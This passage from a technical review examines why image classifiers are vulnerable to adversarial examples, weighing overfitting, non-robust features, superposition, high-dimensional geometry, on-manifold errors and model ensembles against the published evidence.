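Lowering x₁ by 0.06 as well would reduce this to about 0.5%. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ gives the same answers before and after the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into a negative number.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after shifting each weak feature by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for clean data | 99.95% | 0.6% |
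| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

The first classifier is derived from the probabilities of the task rather than trained on a sample, so it has no train-test gap, no fitted noise, zero variance and no training run during which test error could rise. Its error under attack is still above 99%.

The example assumes that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. After the shift, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so a statistician who didn't know about the attack would conclude that the label had changed. The altered input counts as an adversarial example only if some other judge decides the correct label, such as a person who relies on the strong feature and cannot see changes as small as 0.06.

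Tsipras and colleagues prove that every other accurate classifier for this task is vulnerable too. A classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ against changes of 0.06. One input in twenty has a misleading strong feature, and a classifier can get those inputs right only by following the weak features instead. An attacker can make the other nineteen in twenty look just like them by reversing the weak features, so the classifier gets them wrong. The best rule has a clean error of 0.053%, which limits its robust accuracy to about 1%, consistent with the 0.58% above.

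More data would not help. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier) fitted to the full distribution has clean accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1%.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier for MNIST 5s and 7s, which gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. Training on the better-correlated pixels alone produced a robust classifier without adversarial training. Adding the other pixels back improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. They also note that brittle features can arise from noise when training data is finite. The artificial task proves that a model can be vulnerable without overfitting, but a real classifier may well have brittle features that come from noise as well as ones that predict the label on new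 data.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general account of image classifiers. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, they measure two things:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

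robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach within the budget

A robust feature correlates positively with the label both on clean inputs and under attack. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on clean inputs, but an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation. The features in the example above are classified as follows:

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.06 |
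|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Sum of the weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The sum of the weak features is slightly more useful than the strong feature, but it is also the one an attacker can completely reverse. Ordinary training minimises loss on clean inputs, so it does not favour the strong feature for being robust.

Non-robust features can occur in data with only two dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same spread. When the features are independent, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the class label y is +1 or −1, one feature has mean y and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. The weights are 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. This classifier is about 98.7% accurate on clean data,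 but an attacker who can change both features by 0.2 reduces its accuracy to under 8%. The second feature is informative because it varies so little, but for the same reason a small change can move it into the range of the other class. Ilyas and colleagues prove that for a given total variance, vulnerability in this setting is lowest when the data varies equally in every direction. Since the classifier uses the true means and variances, its vulnerability comes from the data distribution and not from overfitting to a sample.

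### Training on images that look mislabelled

These calculations show that useful non-robust features can exist. Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real photographs contain them. They built a new training set in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Make a small adversarial change to the image so that the network classifies it as the target.
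4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.

To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of it. In one, they chose each image's target label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same wrong label. They trained a new network from scratch on each version and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

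| Training data | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the changes had exploited only noise that the first network had fitted, the new network would have learned patterns unrelated to real cats and could not have recognised cats in unaltered test photographs. It often did recognise them, so the patterns that fooled the first network must also occur in clean images of the target class that neither network had seen. These patterns are therefore not fitted noise, and learning them reduces error on clean test images.

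The fixed rule makes the test harder. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a network could learn that things that look like dogs are cats, and it would then misclassify every clean dog. Relying on visible features therefore gives worse accuracy than guessing, so the 43.7% accuracy has to come from the small changes. The fixed rule also addresses an objection to the version with random targets. Gabriel Goh found that the adversarial changes in that version leak a little robust information about the target class, which alone gives the new network a small amount of test accuracy. With the fixed rule, the robust features point to the wrong class.

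In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features instead. They built training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, and a new network given ordinary training on these images had good robust accuracy on the original test set. When they built the images from an ordinarily trained network instead, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. Both new networks were trained the same way, so the difference came from the features in the data.

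*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, calls the conclusion unavoidable that the features behind adversarial examples are "not just the result of overfitting idiosyncracies or noise" in one training set. The experiment supports this well if overfitting means fitting noise. It doesn't rule out the dataset-wide overfitting that Galloway and colleagues had in mind, because the test images come from the same collections as the training images.

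### Changes that carry no useful signal

The experiment also doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran's 2019 comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, makes this point. As Ilyas and colleagues describe it, he constructed adversarial changes that fool a network without exploiting non-robust features. When he used them to build a training set of seemingly mislabelled images, a new network could not learn to classify clean images from it. The changes were also unusual because Nakkiran had designed them not to transfer to other models.

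Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample. They reply that they had shown non-robust features to be one source of vulnerability and had never ruled out others. They argue that even if every other cause were removed, models would remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training does not discourage their use. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their view of transfer, since the changes that carried no signal did not transfer.

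Both sides can be right, because a network may have some sensitive directions that reflect real patterns in the data and others that do not. Overfitting could produce the second kind, since a network that had fitted noise would have sensitive directions with no useful signal, and these would probably differ from one training sample to another. But an untrained network also has such directions, so finding them in a trained network does not prove that it has fitted noise. Nakkiran's counterexample shows that the non-robust features account is incomplete, but it does not show that overfitting explains the remaining vulnerability.

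### Interference inside the network

Non-robust features are patterns in the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) looks for a cause inside the network. The paper uses "feature" differently, to mean a concept that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that evidence for one concept also changes how strongly the network represents others.

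A small example shows how an attacker can use this. Suppose that an input consists of four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and that the correct class is the one with the largest number. A network with only two internal dimensions stores classes 1 to 4 as the directions right, up, left and down. Its scores are then

class 1: x₁ − x₃  class 2: x₂ − x₄  class 3: x₃ − x₁  class 4: x₄ − x₂

For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0), class 1 scores 0.5 and class 2 scores 0.4, so the network correctly outputs class 1. If an attacker raises x₃ from 0 to 0.15, class 1's score falls to 0.35 and the network outputs class 2, even though x₁ is still the largest number. The network can be accurate on ordinary inputs if most of the numbers are usually zero, because they then interfere little with each other. With four internal dimensions, each class could have its own axis, and the attacker could change the output only by changing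 which number is largest.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks to more than 95% accuracy on a task of this type. The overlap between the stored directions predicts which attack should work best. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give about 0. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attempts at each tested budget succeeded.

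They then inserted a narrow layer near the end of vision transformers, a common type of image network. For each successful attack, they measured how much the scores changed for classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the change predicted by the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between measured and predicted changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

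These correlations describe the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeed. The drop to 0.16 suggests that interference between class directions explains little about attacks on CIFAR-10 networks unless something compresses their representations. Weight decay can compress them. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension of the representations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Developers often use weight decay to prevent overfitting, but here it strengthened the proposed mechanism.

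The mechanism does not require overfitting in any of the three senses. In the four-class example, the weakness comes from having only two dimensions for four classes, and a larger or cleaner training sample would not change that. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they expect other causes to matter more in some networks.

In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks one layer at a time, controlling how far apart images of different classes lay in each layer compared with images of the same class. The centres of the classes ended up nearly perpendicular to one another. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, these networks had about the same clean accuracy as conventionally trained networks but were more resistant to one-step attacks and random noise. This fits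 the idea that internal geometry affects robustness separately from clean accuracy. One-step attacks are weak, though, so the improvement might not hold against a stronger attacker.

### Class regions that fill the input space

For each class, Salvatore and colleagues consider every possible image that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence, including images that look meaningless to a person. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start with random noise and change it step by step until the network's confidence in the class passes 90%.

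They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions,

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio equals 1 if the samples vary in a single direction, and equals the total number of dimensions if they vary equally in all of them. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. For a network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the samples for each class had a participation ratio of about 3,060. Natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10, or about 20 dimensions by a second method. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

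Their explanation of adversarial examples is that a region which extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. They support it with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has full dimension. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The class regions of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions and lay further from random points. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of natural images.

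The correlation across the 18 networks is not fully independent evidence. If a network's regions lie close to every point, the search barely changes the noise it starts from, so its samples spread out in almost as many directions as the noise. A high participation ratio may therefore partly reflect how close the regions are. The comparison also cannot establish causation, since adversarial training may reduce both dimension and vulnerability.

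Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to the large number of dimensions in the space of possible images, while the superposition account of Stevinson and colleagues attributes it to too few dimensions inside the network. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that reduces thousands of pixel values to a few internal numbers necessarily gives many very different images almost the same representation.

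Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the effect of noisy labels or the relation between dimension and the train-test gap, so their results leave open whether overfitting enlarges the regions. However, they found equally high dimensions in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text and has no fixed set of class labels. CLIP's regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had participation ratios above 135,000 out of 150,528. No natural images correspond to the random string, so CLIP is unlikely to have acquired that region by memorising examples of it.

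## Which adversarial examples are ordinary test errors

In a space with many dimensions, a set containing only 1% of all inputs can lie close to nearly all the others. If a classifier has a clean test error of 1%, the inputs it gets wrong form a set of this size. Adversarial examples might therefore be ordinary test errors, with the attacker finding the one nearest to a given image.

If so, overfitting matters only because it raises test error. A model with 1% error on both training and test inputs has as many errors for an attacker to find as a model with 0% training error and 1% test error.

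### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

For many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that isn't too small. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In three dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 begins at a height of 0.98 above the centre, and most of the sphere is far from it. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so the cap begins at a height of only 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10. Most other points have a height near zero, so they are about 0.1 from the cap, whereas two random points are about 1.4 apart.

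Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a classification task on this effect in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which sphere it is on. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

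They then attacked it with a version of projected gradient descent that moves each altered point back onto its own sphere after every step. This keeps the altered point a possible input with the same correct label. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

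Their theorem explains why errors this rare can be this close. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. Whatever the classifier, then,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about z/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33 and a distance of 0.10. An error rate of one in 10 million still gives only 0.23. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

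Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured them at several stages of training. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance from a point to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. The relationship between error rate and distance was nearly the same for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters as for a much simpler one. On this task, training set size and network design affected vulnerability mainly through the test error.

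The simpler network's decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so one can calculate whether it makes any errors at all. It separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples when it was trained on unlimited points. When it was trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes, and adversarial examples existed. As with overfitting, the limited sample led to errors on new inputs, but comparing clean training and test error would not have detected them. Adversarial examples can also have causes other than too little data. When Gilmer and colleagues started a network at a perfect solution and continued training, its average test loss kept falling while its worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

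### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that we should expect the same classifier to withstand strong random noise but fail under tiny adversarial changes. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) also describe this contrast in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image correctly, and the image lies at a distance d from the decision boundary. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and that part is itself normal with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when it exceeds d, so

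d = zσ

where z now corresponds to the error rate under noise. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is at a distance of 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23. The noise itself is much longer. On a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values, its typical length is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. An attacker therefore needs a change less than one twentieth as long as noise that fails 99 times out of 100.

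Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks follow this formula. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1% error and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distances for most images were close to the linear prediction. The formula extends the linear explanation of adversarial examples by predicting how far away the nearest error should be, in addition to giving a reason to expect vulnerability.

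The prediction can be far off for a single image. Noise with σ = 0.08 made one network label a photograph of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time, which implies a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. An attack targeting that label found a "poodle" error at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a "poodle" error.

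A second result in the same paper makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a model misclassifies a given share of the noisy versions of an image, half of all the noisy versions lie within zσ of an error. This theorem applies to noisy images, but attacks usually target clean ones. The connection between noise and clean images is an empirical finding with at least one exception. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially is more resistant to small adversarial changes than an ordinary network, but no better under noise.

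Error under noise also differs from ordinary test error, because the test set contains no noisy images. A network with a clean test error of 5% can still fail often on noisy images. Some of that failure is overfitting, in the sense of a gap between training and test accuracy. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images, so what it had learned about noise did not fully carry over to new images.

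### How real images are distributed

The theorem about spheres assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), earlier work proved that however a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable regions, most points lie close to a region other than their own. This result also requires the data to be spread out, which may not be true of photographs.

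Gilmer and colleagues tested their conclusion on MNIST and found that it didn't hold there. They cut the space with a flat boundary, perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, to make a set that contains 1% of the digits but is far from the rest. The table uses ℓ2 distances to compare this set with the errors of two real networks.

| Set of errors on MNIST | Share of images in the set | Average distance to the set |
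|---|---|---|
| Constructed by a flat cut | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The measured distances for both networks may be too high, because an attack can miss the nearest error. Still, the adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors on clean test images as the ordinary one, but its nearest errors are almost four times as far away. On MNIST, then, the amount of test error does not determine how close the errors are, and the ordinary network's errors are much closer than its error rate requires.

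Later work reached a similar conclusion by estimating concentration from samples of real data. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a more accurate method and concluded that concentration should not count as the main cause, at least on the image datasets tested. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these estimates allow much more robustness than the best models achieve.

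A theorem from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) shows how much depends on the spread of the data. It applies even to a classifier with no clean errors. Inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and U is the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in it. As long as the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class, the probability that an input from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε is at least

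1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and ε = 1 would give a probability of 99.3%. A change of length 1 is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where two random points are about 22.6 apart. But if the class is confined to a tiny part of the cube, U is very large and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how tightly real image classes are confined. They used photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and images to be classified by which of ten AI generators made them. For each class, they found the smallest box that contains all the images and has its sides aligned with the directions in which those images vary. They express the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number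 of dimensions, so e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the side lengths. For the seed photographs, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the mean side length shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

With λ = 0.80 and 3,072 dimensions, U is at least e^2458. The guarantee is then above zero only when ε exceeds about 28, which is more than the distance between two random points in the cube. The theorem still holds but is useless for these images. The exact values of λ are less certain, because each class began with only a few hundred or a few thousand images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to flip, rotate, crop and filter these to obtain the 30,000 or more needed for the calculation.

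Confinement does not make a class safe either. According to a result by Pal and colleagues, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined in this way, but the classes must also be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who rely on this result, could not check the separation, so they measured vulnerability directly by attacking 192 networks at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Each network was given images at only one resolution, and the lower-resolution images were shrunken copies of the higher-resolution ones.

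Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the generated images. A 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many pixel values as a 64 × 64 one, so the total ℓ2 length of the change still grew. It grew more slowly than the ℓ2 length of the image, so the change became smaller relative to the image.

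The networks for larger images tended to have lower clean test error, so they should have been harder to fool if adversarial examples were simply ordinary test errors. They were easier to fool, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

The number of dimensions cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* compares CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, so that both tasks have ten classes and nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The paper attributes much of the difference to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images.

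### Examples on and off the data manifold

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. The images that a data source can produce form a much smaller set, which researchers call the data manifold. They often picture it as a thin curved surface because a few quantities, such as the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit, account for most of the variation. An on-manifold adversarial example is an altered image that the source could have produced and whose correct label is unchanged. An off-manifold example is one the source would never produce, such as a digit with faint computed noise in its normally black background.

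The attack on the two spheres produced on-manifold examples by construction, but nobody has an equation for the manifold of real images. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) dealt with this in two ways. They created a synthetic dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. They wrote the program that generates these images, so they knew the manifold exactly. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they trained a generative model for each class, with an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns such a list back into an image.

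They could then attack each classifier in two ways:

- The regular attack changes the pixels directly, by up to 0.3 each, using projected gradient descent.
- The on-manifold attack changes the short list of numbers by up to 0.3 each and decodes the result. On FONTS, it changes how the program transforms the letter.

Regular attacks add what looks like random noise, whereas on-manifold attacks make recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Stutz and colleagues also measured how far the regular adversarial examples were from the manifold. On FONTS and EMNIST, the distance was almost equal to the length of the change, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

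To see how each kind of vulnerability depends on generalisation, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. They measured each attack's success rate only on test images that the network had classified correctly, so that a fall in clean error would not automatically lower it. As the training set grew, clean test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of regular attacks barely changed, except on networks with adversarial training.

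Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, but that resistance to regular attacks is largely independent of test error when only the amount of training data varies. This is evidence against attributing adversarial vulnerability to overfitting, in the sense of a gap between training and test error. A network trained on 250 images normally has a much larger gap than one trained on 40,000, so if this gap caused the vulnerability, adding data should have made regular attacks harder.

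The second half of that conclusion may not hold. A budget of 0.3 is large for an ordinary network on images like these, and a moderate improvement in robustness would not show up under an attack that almost always succeeds. Stutz and colleagues partly address this with a check on CelebA, where better generalisation also did not increase the average size of the change needed to fool the network.

The first half is partly true by definition, since any misclassified image the source can produce is an error on the data. In the experiment, the attacker also found fewer on-manifold errors as test error fell. This need not always happen, because even a huge test set can miss on-manifold errors. Gilmer and colleagues' network made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had errors close to typical points.

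A learned manifold is also only an approximation. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their decoded characters are not strictly on the true manifold and most of their on-manifold faces are not very realistic. A classifier might fail on such an image because the decoder distorted it, which would make an off-manifold error look like an on-manifold one. The decoder may also fail to produce some real images, and the attack would then miss any errors among them. FONTS avoids both problems, and the relationship was clearest there, but its images are far simpler than photographs.

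### Testing for overfitting to a test set

Adversarial examples can also help detect overfitting. Researchers have used the same public test sets for years, keeping the models that score well and discarding the others. A model may therefore have a lower error on the test set than on new data, which is a form of overfitting to the test set. Researchers can check for this by collecting a new test set, but even small differences in how they collect it can change the error.

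Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, proposed a check that needs only the original test set. An attack moves correctly classified images to nearby images that the model gets wrong, and leaves misclassified images where they are. This raises the error, so each error is then given a smaller weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + number of neighbouring images that the attack would move to this one)

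Suppose there are ten equally likely images and the model gets only one of them, E, wrong. The true error is 10%. If the attack changes three of the other images into E, four of the ten are now E, and the attacked error is 40%. Weighting each of those four by 1/4 brings the estimate back to 10%. Now suppose the test set contains the other nine images but not E, perhaps because researchers chose a model that happened to do well on those nine. The ordinary test error is 0%, but the weighted estimate is 3 × 1/4 ÷ 9 = 8.3%. In a big enough sample, a difference this large is evidence that the model depends on the test set.

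The weights are correct only if the original and altered images are equally likely to occur. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore shifted each photograph by up to five pixels, which is reasonable for ImageNet because its photographs are not carefully centred. The method would not suit MNIST or CIFAR-10, where objects are centred.

The first test of the method used the 1.27 million ImageNet training images, on which a trained model certainly depends. The method detected this dependence in the VGG16 network with 99.9994% confidence. On the test set, it found no sign that VGG16 was overfitted (p = 0.96). For another design, ResNet50, the p-value was 1 even with the results of 120 separately trained networks combined.

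The test may be too weak to find a small effect. It also failed to detect overfitting to the training set when Werpachowski and colleagues used only as many training images as there are test images. They give independent reasons to expect little overfitting, including the large test set and the fairly small number of designs researchers had tried on it. Evidence of overfitting comes from a mismatch between the ordinary error and the reweighted error. A successful attack alone is not evidence, because both networks were vulnerable to the shifts whether or not they had overfitted to the test set.

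## Variance between training runs and sensitivity to the input

Variance is how much a model's predictions differ between training runs. A network that changes its answer after an invisible change to a photograph is sensitive to its input, which is a different kind of instability, though people often describe unstable models as having "high variance". Variance could still be a cause of adversarial vulnerability, and if it is, training many models and averaging their outputs should be a simple remedy.

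### One kind of instability without the other

A predictor that always outputs the share of positive labels in its training sample, whatever the input, varies between training runs but has no sensitivity to the input. With 100 training examples and half of all labels positive, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025.

A fixed linear rule can be sensitive to its input, but it has no variance between training runs. Suppose the rule multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by 0.01 and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. If the inputs are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the total also has a standard deviation of 1. Shifting every input by 0.03 moves the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, which is enough to change most answers.

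Trained networks usually have some of both, so we need a test that separates them. Suppose we train M models on independent samples and average their outputs. At an altered input x′, the expected squared error of the average is

‖y − f̄(x′)‖² + (variance at x′) / M

where f̄ is again the average over all possible training samples. Averaging divides the second term by M and leaves the first unchanged. If variance causes the vulnerability, the first term should be small even at altered inputs, and the attacked error should fall towards the clean error as M grows. If the models tend to make the same mistake at x′, then f̄ makes it too, and averaging more of them won't help.

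The formula treats x′ as fixed, but a real attacker chooses it after seeing the finished system. A fair test therefore has to attack the averaged model, not only one of its members.

### Ensembles under attack

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea that individual models have quirks that averaging would remove. They trained twelve networks on MNIST, using different random seeds for the initial weights, the order of the training images and dropout (a technique that randomly switches off units during training). When they attacked the whole ensemble with ε = 0.25, its error was 91.1%. A single network of this kind had an error of 89.4% under a one-step attack with the same ε, so averaging gave no visible protection.

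The ensemble's error was still 87.9% when the attack was designed against only one of its twelve members. The attack did not use the other eleven networks, yet the average was wrong almost as often, so most of what the attack exploited must have been common to the members.

In a linear example with invented numbers, averaging models removes the vulnerability that comes from sampling noise but not the vulnerability that comes from the real pattern. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. Each trained model gives every feature a weight of 0.01, from the real pattern, plus or minus 0.02 at random, from noise in its own training sample. An attacker who moves each feature by ε can lower the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is about 200 for one model and 100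 for the average of unlimited models, because the random parts cancel. The average score in favor of the correct label is about 3 in both cases.

| Models averaged | Clean accuracy | ε that cancels the average score | Accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 0.015 | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 99.5% | 0.030 | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 99.9% | 0.030 | 0.1% |

Averaging the models nearly eliminates errors on clean inputs and doubles the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. Adding more models after that does not increase it further, because the weights that remain are the ones all the models share. Fitted noise made the single model easier to attack, but a slightly larger perturbation still defeats the averaged model.

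The test by Goodfellow and colleagues could have missed a benefit of this size, because a budget of 0.25 is so large that ordinary MNIST networks misclassify nearly every perturbed image. Doubling the required change might not affect the error rate noticeably. Their twelve networks also shared one training set, so averaging them removes variation between random seeds but keeps any quirk of that set that all twelve fitted. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which suggests that part of the shared weakness isn't specific to one sample, but the ensemble test alone doesn't establish this.

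He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured how large a change was needed to fool a model instead of the model's error at a fixed budget. One system they attacked combines a general MNIST classifier with specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. Its designers had hoped that no attacker could fool all of them at once. He, Wei and colleagues searched for changes that made the generalist and every relevant specialist agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit. They succeeded on every image they tried, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.50, 81.2% more than a single classifier required.

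Part of that increase may come from the random choice of target. For the 33 images whose target was a digit often confused with the original, the average change was 1.86. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues combined three detectors for adversarial examples. Evading all three raised the required change from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. Both systems combine different defences, so they don't directly test the averaging of retrained copies, but as in the linear example, the attacker has to make a larger change and still succeeds.

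How much the members share depends on how they were made. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, counted how many different altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. They compared three pools of MNIST classifiers:

- In the least diverse pool, the networks differed only in their initial weights.
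- In the middle pool, they also differed in training data splits, data augmentation, optimisation and regularisation.
- In the most diverse pool, they differed in architecture as well.

At a small budget of ε = 0.05, the pool with varied architectures required substantially more distinct attacks than the pools with varied random seeds or varied training splits. Networks that differ only in their random seeds are therefore a poor choice for an ensemble. However, the measure takes its highest value when no set of attacks fools enough of the pool, so a pool can score well because its members are individually hard to fool, even if they share weaknesses.

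A second experiment avoids much of this problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 networks with varied designs and trained them further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single "teacher" network. Afterwards, an attacker needed fewer distinct changes to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on the individual networks succeeded about as often as before. The networks' weaknesses had become more alike without noticeably changing how vulnerable each network was. This is hard to explain if disagreement between models makes each of them vulnerable.

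### Bayesian averaging

A Bayesian neural network is a more principled way to average. It has a probability distribution over weights rather than a single set, and weights that fit the training data and agree with prior assumptions get more probability. Its prediction is the average over this distribution. Where the training data don't determine the answer, plausible networks should disagree, and a user could take that disagreement as a sign that an input is suspicious.

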